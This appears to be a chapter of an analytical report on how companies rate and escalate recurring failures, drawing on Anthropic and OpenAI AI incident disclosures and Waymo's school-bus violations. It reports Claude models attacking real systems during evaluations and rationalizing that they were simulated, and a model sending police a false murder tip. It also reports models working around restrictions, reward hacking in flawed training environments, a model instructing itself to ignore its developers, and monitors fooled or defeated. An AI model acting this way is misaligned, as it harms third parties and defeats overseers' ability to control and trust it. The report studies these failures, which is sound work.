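| July 30 | Published an account that blamed the test setup more than the models |
| August | Found a fourth incident, from January |
| August 31 | Described the incidents as a security failure and two problems with the models' behavior |
| September 9 | Judged the models' conduct misaligned and the incidents serious |
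| October 9 | Reported less severe actions on real websites |

The first rating appears in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. The company considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test, and alignment is the extent to which a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic based this judgment largely on the models' written reasoning, which described the real systems as part of the exercise. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models stopped when it recognized that its target was real.

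Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew this judgment. Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the records, sometimes changing the evidence they saw. Giving Claude Mythos 5 clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation had little effect on its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. The newest model went on attacking in most of its reruns, so its decision to stop in the original test may have been luck. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they had been reckless. It also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

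Anthropic raised its rating of the incidents because it had changed its mind about the cause. They had done no more harm between July and September, but the cause affects what is likely to happen next. Closing the connection ends the danger from a misconfiguration, while a reckless model can cause trouble wherever people use it.

Anthropic had also seen this failure before, and had described milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Counting cases might not have prompted an earlier escalation, because the company found that biased reasoning had generally become less common from one released model to the next. Mythos 5 was an outlier that an average across models would have obscured. In simulated repeats of its incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer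 models. That is a large improvement, but the problem is not fully fixed, although Anthropic cautions that it is difficult to know how concerning the lower figure is.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's first search had missed some of the relevant records. After finding the fourth incident, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

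Finding all four known incidents is only modest evidence that the search was thorough. A search that detected half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and one that detected 80% would do so about 41% of the time. The known incidents may also be the easiest ones to find. A model's reasoning can also mislead the model that checks it. Anthropic tested this with a monitor that reads models' reasoning, and the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated.

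Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a much smaller set of tests with a much higher failure rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), compared with 6 of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search (about 1 in 23,500). The two rates are compatible because they measure exposure differently. Anthropic's search covered many kinds of runs in which a model merely could have reached the internet.

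### From "very low" to "low"

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a Next Web article about the report, says it is uncommon for a safety report to correct the previous one.

This rating covers the overall danger from the company's models, so small incidents can add up to change it even if each keeps a low grade. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, which lets it reconsider the rating regularly. The marketplace could likewise review its rating for refund errors every quarter, even if no statistical test has produced a signal. But unless labels like "very low" and "low" correspond to ranges of probabilities, outsiders can't tell whether the estimated risk rose by a tenth or by a factor of ten.

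### The false police tip

The October disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers smaller failures, including Claude models submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the earlier incidents.

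Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while practicing tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic found it in its logs 72 days later, on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police nine days after that, on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police publicly criticized the delay.

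Anthropic's low rating is reasonable for the harm that happened. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective wasted time on it. But this was partly luck. A detective who took the tip seriously might have questioned witnesses or raised a family's hopes. The case deserves a higher rating than "minimal" when judged by its worst credible outcome, though a lower one than the break-ins.

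It is less clear whether the October cases belong with the earlier ones. Anthropic classed most of them as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This closely resembles the recklessness Anthropic had described in September, in which models kept trying to solve a task even if this could cause harm. If both come from the same tendency, the minor cases are further examples of a failure that Anthropic already considers serious, and they show that it also occurs outside cybersecurity exercises. Engineers would have to test whether the same training changes reduce both, because comparing how much harm each case did can't settle the question.

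Regardless of the rating, once Anthropic knew about the problem, it quickly switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

### What companies disclose about these decisions

In September 2026, OpenAI published the most specific procedure so far, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports of six cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks:

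- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI will report the case publicly within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** it will report the case within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation:** it will take longer, generally because the case is complex and involves other organizations.

OpenAI employees who think the company should disclose a case can take it to senior leadership if the reviewers overrule them. The company also says it favors disclosure when a case's importance is uncertain. This should help with recurring minor failures, whose importance is often uncertain at first.

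The deadlines, however, apply only after somebody notices a failure. They would not have shortened the 72 days in which nobody knew about the police tip. OpenAI's own cases had similar delays. It says it observed the six in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025. If both dates are right, that case went unnoticed for more than four months.

The tracks sort cases by how much investigation they need, not by severity, and they have no rule for a failure that keeps happening. One of the six reports concerns a model that wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 examples of this. It would be useful to know whether OpenAI would have handled the case differently if it had found two examples or 2,000.

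OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explains more clearly who makes decisions. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* names Sandhini Agarwal as the group's chair in 2025. But the framework deals with severe harms such as those from biological weapons and cyberattacks, so it is not clear that a flattering tone would have reached the group.

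OpenAI's account of the sycophancy case doesn't identify who approved the launch, and Anthropic's accounts don't identify who chose the July rating or who overturned it. Companies have a good reason to leave out names. Anthropic refers to a "blameless postmortem culture", in which investigators look for causes instead of culprits so that people will admit mistakes. A company can keep that culture and still publish the role of the person who made each decision, what evidence they had and when they had it. Readers could then see whether the person who rated the failure was also responsible for shipping the product.

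METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, grades the severity of incidents that companies disclose. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws on sources including 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. METR cautions that public accounts often contain very little information, and that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch. Because a company that discloses more will appear to have more incidents, these counts can't be used to compare Anthropic with OpenAI.

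### How organizations get used to a failure

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past rubber seals in one of the booster rockets. The design allowed for no damage to these seals, but engineers had seen some as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated, found an explanation and judged the risk acceptable. The next flights returned safely, which seemed to confirm the judgment, and when worse damage appeared, the engineers repeated the process. Vaughan found that NASA's staff had mostly followed the rules, but the amount of damage they considered normal had grown.

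The same thing could happen with the marketplace's refund errors, even if the marketplace follows the earlier advice to freeze its baseline and require a manager's approval to raise it. Suppose errors rise by 25%, from 8 a week to 10. The manager sees that 10 errors caused no scandal and approves 10 as the new baseline. After three more 25% increases, each approved for the same reason, the assistant makes almost 20 errors a week. The manager should compare every request with the original 8, not with the last approved level.

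Anthropic has described something similar in its model training. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks in "environments" and receives rewards for success. If an environment has a flaw that lets the model cheat, the model can learn to cheat elsewhere. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives and left flawed environments in use, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company thinks such lapses may have contributed to the summer's incidents.

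The reviewers may have dismissed flags because they had too much work, or because the monitors raised so many false alarms that dismissing a flag was usually right. Neither would be normalization in Vaughan's sense. Anthropic seems to suspect a mix of causes, because it is tightening the criteria for dismissing flags and trying to make the monitors more precise. Giving reviewers the same flagged environment a year apart, without telling them it was a repeat, could help distinguish these explanations. If they rejected it the first time and accepted it the second, their standards probably slipped.

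### Who is best placed to rate a failure

People can get used to a failure without bad intentions, but they can also have reasons to rate it low. A high rating can delay a launch, trigger a legal reporting deadline and bring bad publicity for the product's team. Raters can keep ratings low without lying, because many cases are ambiguous and someone who always chooses the milder interpretation can defend each choice.

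The usual argument for letting companies re-rate their own failures is that the engineers closest to a system understand it best, while outsiders may overestimate or underestimate how serious a fault is. Two cases support this. In the sycophancy case, experienced testers who had talked with the model noticed something that the overall statistics didn't show. In the case of the routing bug, users knew that their answers had become worse but couldn't have known that servers were to blame.

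Anthropic still made a mistake in July, even though its first account came from its Frontier Red Team, which runs such tests itself. Blaming the setup meant accepting blame for a badly run test, so the rating wasn't simply self-serving. But a faulty setup was also the less alarming explanation for a company that sells the models. The team worked fast and took the models' reasoning at face value. Another month of work with other methods led to a different conclusion.

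*The Challenger Launch Decision* offers evidence both for and against letting engineers judge how serious a failure is. On the night before the launch, engineers who worked on the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather, and managers overruled them. But engineers who worked closely with the seals had also accepted earlier damage to them as normal. It therefore makes sense for engineers to establish what happened and why, and for somebody else to decide how serious it is.

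### Separating the rater from the product owner

Companies have tried several arrangements that take at least part of the decision away from the people responsible for the product:

| Arrangement | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another team reviews the failure | OpenAI's safety and alignment teams assess cases that employees flag | Both teams answer to the same executives |
| Staff can appeal | OpenAI employees can take a disagreement to senior leadership | Somebody has to be willing to challenge colleagues |
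| Nothing returns to use until it passes a review | Anthropic required every repaired training environment to pass a new check | It slows down work, including on things that were never faulty |
| Outsiders review the records | METR is investigating Anthropic's test incidents | Reviews come late and depend on access |

Under the third arrangement, Anthropic keeps a repaired environment out of use until someone shows that it works. Normally, a flawed environment stays in use until a reviewer shows that it is faulty, and a tired reviewer will let some through. The company froze changes to its environments for about a month in April 2026 and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems. Few companies would accept such a long pause for every minor failure, but the marketplace could apply the rule to one feature. For instance, it could keep the assistant's ability to refuse refunds switched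 off until a tester outside the product team has approved the repair.

Preparing for an outside review can uncover missed failures before the review begins. While preparing records for METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed, including the fourth incident. The agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. Those terms matter because a reviewer who sees only the cases a company selects can check their ratings but can't look for others. METR also reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, but didn't publish the result until October 20. Outside review is therefore better for correcting a company's standards than for deciding whether to shut a system down immediately.

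Outsiders can also test whether a company's monitoring works. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, tried to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Such tests are useful because even an impartial rater can't assess a failure that no monitor has detected.

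Eight reports a week are few enough for the marketplace to handle without a committee. An engineer could write down the apparent root cause, and a customer-service manager who has no stake in the assistant's launch dates could set the rating. Anyone could raise a rating, but lowering one would require a second person's agreement and a written reason. This rule would produce some unnecessary escalations, so the company should set a date for reviewing each raised rating.

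A service with thousands of reports a week could have an independent second rater grade a random sample without seeing the product team's grades. If neither rater tends to be milder, their disagreements should go in both directions about equally. Suppose they disagree about 20 reports, and the product team gave the lower grade in 17 of them. The chance of the product team giving the lower grade at least 17 times would be about 1 in 800 if neither rater tended to be milder. The second rater could be the one who is too strict, so a third person should grade those 20 reports before the company decides whether to stop the product team from rating reports.

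## How outsiders force escalation: Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses

When a company rates its own failure too low, outsiders can sometimes make it reconsider. This happened to Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Starting in August 2025, its driverless cars repeatedly and illegally passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The cars hit nobody in these incidents, so each one would get the lowest grade on a scale based on harm, however many there were.

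In this report's terms, passing a stopped school bus without hurting anyone is at most a near miss. The US authorities call each such pass an incident. So does the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Safety Incidents and Regulatory Scrutiny* (2025), an entry in the organization's news monitor, even though nobody had been injured.

### One video and two million miles a week

In September 2025, the Atlanta station WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The car stopped at first, then crossed in front of the bus near students who were getting off. It drove down the other side past the stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the bus.

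On October 17, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation. The opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), lists one media report, no crashes and no injuries. The agency still thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

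NHTSA escalated a recurring failure after seeing one instance, reasoning from how much Waymo's cars drive instead of waiting to count more incidents. The cars share their software, so a fault in one is probably present in many. The same reasoning would be much weaker for a human driver, because one person's mistake is little evidence about how others drive.

The agency needed the television station because federal rules require Waymo to report crashes, but a car that passes a stopped school bus without crashing can go unreported. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and the company told the agency the same day (NHTSA, 2026).

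### How Austin counted the passes

The Austin Independent School District in Texas had better evidence than a single video. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that all 519 of the district's buses have cameras. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, software sends possible violations from the recordings to a contractor, whose staff remove the ones that don't appear to break the law. The district's police then review the rest and mail a citation to the vehicle's owner.

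The district found 19 violations by Waymo cars between August 19 and November 14, or about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. By mid-January the count had reached 24. Children were visible in seven of at least 22 recordings, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*.

These counts are better evidence than near misses usually have. Each violation is on video, and people outside Waymo decided whether it broke the law. But the counts cover only Austin. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations, but someone there had to see each one happen. The difference between 19 and six may reflect Austin's cameras more than any difference in how the cars drove.

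### The software fault

Waymo explained the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a stopped school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way.

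Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22, the same day as the Atlanta pass. In October, engineers found the fault while investigating a rise in the rate of such passes. On October 30, the Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, which reached every affected car between November 5 and 17.

So Waymo noticed the rise and fixed a cause of it. It is unclear how much outside pressure contributed. NHTSA had opened its evaluation 13 days before the committee's decision, but the engineers may already have been working on the problem.

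The fault also doesn't explain every pass. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all dated between September 25 and November 14. Even if all 12 came from Austin, at least seven of the district's 19 violations were not among them. Some of those seven or more may have had another cause that the fix did not address.

### Violations after the fix

Waymo told the district on November 5 that software updates were in place. The district counted five more violations after that. On November 20 its lawyer demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

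Those five violations may not mean that the fix failed, because all five happened by November 14, when some cars may still have been running the old software. But the district had heard that the problem was solved and then saw it continue, so it had good reason to doubt the next assurance.

The violations after November 17 matter more. In early December, the district provided seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. The district's transportation director said two or three more violations followed.

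The Austin count rose by five between mid-November and mid-January. If schools were open for 13 weeks before the fix was complete and about six weeks after, the weekly rate fell from about 1.5 to 0.8. Even if the fix had done nothing, a fall at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The early count therefore couldn't show whether the fix had reduced the rate, but it did show that the passes hadn't stopped.

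### Waymo's refusal to stop at school hours

Waymo refused to suspend service. When it announced its recall on December 5, it said the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. If so, the refusal was defensible, because during a suspension many passengers would have traveled in human-driven cars, which would have passed stopped buses more often.

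Waymo also had options between full service and none. Phil Koopman, a longtime researcher on self-driving car safety, suggested two in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*: putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking data to avoid stopped buses. Either would have kept some service running while Waymo checked the repair.

Waymo has since accepted limits of this kind for other failures. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) describes 13 reported incidents in freeway construction zones in April and May 2026, after which Waymo kept its cars off freeways. Waymo (2026) said the limits would last until engineers had found and dealt with the causes. It began returning cars to freeways on June 25, nine days after it started installing an update. It also restricted driving in bad weather while it worked on a permanent repair for a fault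 that could send cars into floodwater (NHTSA, 2026).

Waymo vehicles had passed stopped school buses 19 times in one city when the company refused the district's request. The freeway incidents may each have been more dangerous, or Waymo may have learned from the school bus case. Either way, the company was able to restrict service before it had a complete fix.

### Why recall cars that already had the fix?

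On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations emailed Waymo about the district's letter, asking whether it had stopped driving during school hours, whether it had developed a fix and whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eight days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall the software. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on December 10.

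Waymo owned all the cars, and every one had received the update by November 17, so the recall didn't require anyone to bring a car to a garage. It changed the legal status of the failure from a bug that the company had fixed to a safety defect on the public record, which this report calls a reclassification.

The timing suggests that NHTSA's question influenced the decision, but doesn't prove it. Waymo says its board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The reclassification had a practical effect because NHTSA can later investigate whether a recall's remedy was adequate.

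### The wrong answer on January 12

In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, opened its own investigation. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo vehicle passing a stopped school bus after both the update and the recall.

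At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same.

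School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) has a headline that overstates the NTSB's findings. The NTSB reported that the worker gave a wrong answer, but it hasn't determined the probable cause. It still has to establish why the car needed help to recognize a bus with its lights flashing, what the worker could see, and why one wrong answer was enough to set the car moving.

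### Is it the same failure?

In the January pass, as in the earlier ones, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove on too soon. Reviewers who group failures by behavior would therefore put them together. Grouping by apparent root cause would separate them, because software wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus in the autumn, while a person gave the car false information in January.

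Both kinds of pass would fit a broader description of the cause, in which the car stopped correctly and something then overrode that decision. One safeguard might prevent both, such as keeping the car still until its cameras confirm that the stop arm has folded back. This is speculative, since the January car may not have recognized the stop arms at all.

Waymo defined the problem more narrowly than NHTSA did. Its recall covers a specific software fault, so the company could truthfully say that it had repaired the defect it described, but NHTSA's investigation covers any case of a Waymo vehicle passing a school bus with its stop arm out, whatever the cause. NHTSA also asked about the role of remote workers in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on December 3, almost six weeks before one of those workers gave the wrong answer.

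NHTSA's boundary is better for deciding whether the problem is over, because a child crossing the road faces the same danger whichever part of the system failed. Choosing a repair still requires knowing the cause. Likewise, the marketplace could close the repair task for its old policy page, but it should keep the escalation open while the assistant still refuses valid returns.

### Testing the claim that nobody was hurt

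Waymo points out that there were no collisions in these events and says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, made both points in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*.

The lack of collisions is only somewhat reassuring. By the same reasoning as for the 20 harmless cases of charger advice, 24 passes without a collision are consistent with a collision risk of up to about 12% per pass. The real risk is probably much lower, because Waymo says the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working while the cars drove past the buses.

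But even working sensors can't prevent every collision. In the Santa Monica case, a nine-year-old girl ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said its car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). No school bus was involved, but a bus can hide a child at least as well as an SUV. Drivers have to stop for school buses partly because braking after a child appears may be too late.

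### Are human drivers worse?

Human drivers also illegally pass many stopped school buses. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that Austin had mailed drivers more than 6,700 citations for this since August 2025. Waymo's 19 violations equal about 0.28% of that number.

That percentage is meaningless unless we also know how often vehicles encounter a school bus with its stop arm out. As with the error reports from Spanish-speaking customers, the useful comparison is between Waymo's share of the illegal passes and its share of those encounters.

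Waymo's cars did about as well as the average driver if they made up one in 350 of the vehicles that met a stopped Austin bus, but ten times worse if they made up only one in 3,500. Koopman's back-of-the-envelope estimate is that they did perhaps ten times worse. The Austin cameras make a fair comparison possible because they record human-driven and driverless cars in the same way.

In its December request, NHTSA asked Waymo for the missing number, how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. Dividing the passes in Austin by that figure would understate Waymo's failure rate, because the figure includes encounters from every city where Waymo operates.

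Waymo's overall safety record doesn't show that its cars handle stopped school buses safely. The company says it has 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and NPR notes that independent analyses support its claim to be safer overall. Those figures are relevant to whether robotaxis should be on the road, but a driver with an excellent record can still be bad at one unusual task. The August release made Waymo's cars worse at handling stopped school buses.

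The five other vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street are good evidence that illegal passing is common and that the Waymo car, which stopped before any of them passed, wasn't uniquely careless. But they don't settle how Waymo cars compare with human drivers. The NTSB examined this case because a Waymo car passed the bus. It would not have learned in the same way about cases where human drivers passed and a Waymo car waited, or where everyone waited. The six decisions also may not have been independent, since a driver who sees others pass may follow them.

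A repeated failure also means something different for a company than for a human driver. A citation may change one driver's behavior, and Koopman says only about 2% of cited drivers in Austin offend again. He suggests that a human with dozens of such violations would probably lose their license. Comparing one person with a whole fleet is unfair because the fleet meets far more buses. Still, a company can correct its entire fleet at once, so it has less excuse for a fault that keeps returning.

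### What happened after March

In November 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked. The query, opened on November 6, covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix in every affected car.

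"Most" is a count, so it doesn't show whether the passes became less frequent after the fix. In an invented example, there are 40 passes in the nine weeks before November 17 and 60 in the 30 school weeks after. Most come after the fix, even though the rate falls from 4.4 a week to 2. If the fleet was also growing, the rate per encounter would have fallen further. But NHTSA's request in December covered incidents from the previous three years. If its count before the fix also covers such a long period, a majority in the year after would look much worse.

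Outsiders can't do this calculation because NHTSA has kept the total confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports this. In response to the news, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

If that is correct and complete, it is good evidence of improvement. March to early November includes roughly 20 school weeks. At the rate Austin recorded after the November update, about 0.8 violations a week, there would have been about 17 in that time, and seeing none by chance would be extremely unlikely.

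However, a lack of citations doesn't show that no passes occurred. Somebody has to record a pass and decide to issue a citation, and most buses outside Austin may have no camera. The first known case of the software fault produced no citation even though Waymo's own monitoring recorded it. Waymo could strengthen its claim by publishing how many passes its monitoring has found since March, and out of how many encounters with stopped school buses.

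### How NHTSA gets from a complaint to a recall

An NHTSA defect investigation normally has two stages. In the first, the preliminary evaluation, investigators collect reports and question the manufacturer to see whether there may be a safety defect. If the answer is unclear or worrying, they can move to an engineering analysis, where they study the problem's cause, frequency and consequences in more detail and may run tests. They can close the case at either stage.

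Manufacturers often recall a product before the investigation ends, as Waymo did. If a manufacturer won't, NHTSA can send it a letter requesting a recall. The agency can then announce an initial decision that a defect exists, let the manufacturer and the public respond, and order a recall. The manufacturer can challenge the order in court.

The legal test is whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, so NHTSA considers both how often something fails and what could happen when it does. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle has a defect if there is a "significant number of failures" in normal use. Whether the number is significant depends on the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and the part's importance to safety. The number need not be a large percentage of the vehicles sold.

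This test suits recurring minor failures much better than a harm-based severity scale because it treats repetition as evidence of a defect and doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. For a car that fails to wait for children, a few failures should be enough to show a defect. Waymo's argument about human drivers also fits the test, which compares a part with similar parts, although a court would have to decide whether a human is a comparable part.

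NHTSA can also compel answers. Its request to Waymo carried penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A company that ignored one question would take almost 14 years to reach that maximum, so a court order is probably a greater threat than the fines to a company as large as Alphabet, Waymo's parent.

### Who can overrule the company

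The NTSB can demand evidence, but it can't order a recall or take cars off the road. It issues recommendations, and Koopman notes that NHTSA has failed to respond satisfactorily to several earlier ones. He expected the final report on the school buses to take 12 to 24 months, until 2027 or early 2028, which is much too late to protect children during the current school year. The report will mainly help other robotaxi companies, which could learn from details that Waymo would otherwise keep to itself.

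EU medical-device authorities can challenge a manufacturer's severity rating more directly. Under Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation, patients and doctors can report a suspected serious incident to the authority, which informs the manufacturer. If the manufacturer thinks the incident isn't serious, it must explain why. The authority can reject the explanation and require the manufacturer to submit a serious-incident report and follow up.

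That procedure would be useful for AI products. It makes sense for the company to give its view first because it has the technical data, but the company doesn't make the final decision. The weakness is that the authority has to disagree about a particular incident. If each incident really is minor, the authority may have no reason to object until somebody puts the incidents together, as the Austin district did.

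| Who | Evidence | Power to make the company act | What it can close |
|---|---|---|---|
| School district | Can offer its videos and counts, but can't demand Waymo's data | None over Waymo's service; it can ask, and its police can issue citations | Its own complaint |
| Waymo | Has the driving data and chooses what to publish | Can restrict service or recall its software | Its internal case |
| NHTSA | Can demand documents and data | Can order a recall | Its investigation |
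| NTSB | Can demand documents and data | Can only recommend | Its investigation |
| EU device authority | Can receive reports from patients and doctors, and demand an explanation | Can require a serious-incident report and follow-up | Its assessment |

The school district had the best public evidence but the least power to act on it. Its count mattered because NHTSA could take it to Waymo and ask questions the company had to answer. A city without bus cameras would have had much less evidence to offer. Outsiders who want to force escalation of other AI failures will need a similar way to collect cases. For example, a consumer group could gather wrong refund answers from many customers.

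### Who decides that a failure is over

Waymo could close its repair task in November 2025, when the update had reached every car. NHTSA didn't have to accept the update as a fix, and a year later it still hadn't. Its recall query could end with the agency accepting the remedy or seeking a new or wider recall. NHTSA took about five and a half months to close a recall query about another manufacturer, according to its *Recall 19V-293 Post Remedy Failures* (2025). At a similar pace, the Waymo query would close in April 2027.

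NHTSA can close an investigation because the remaining risk doesn't justify further action, so closing one wouldn't prove that Waymo's cars always stop. The agency can also open another investigation if new evidence arrives.

As with the marketplace's repairs, it would help if Waymo and NHTSA agreed in advance on what a successful fix has to achieve. Suppose they decided that cars should illegally pass fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000. By the rule of three, 30,000 encounters in a row without an illegal pass would be good evidence that the cars had met the target. At 3,000 encounters a week, that would take ten school weeks.

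The count would have to include every time a car passed a stopped bus, whether software or a remote worker caused it, and even if no one issued a citation. Someone outside Waymo should check a sample of the encounters, since any pass Waymo's monitoring missed would otherwise count as a success. A major software release should restart the count, because a routine update introduced the fault behind the recall after the cars had driven 100 million miles.
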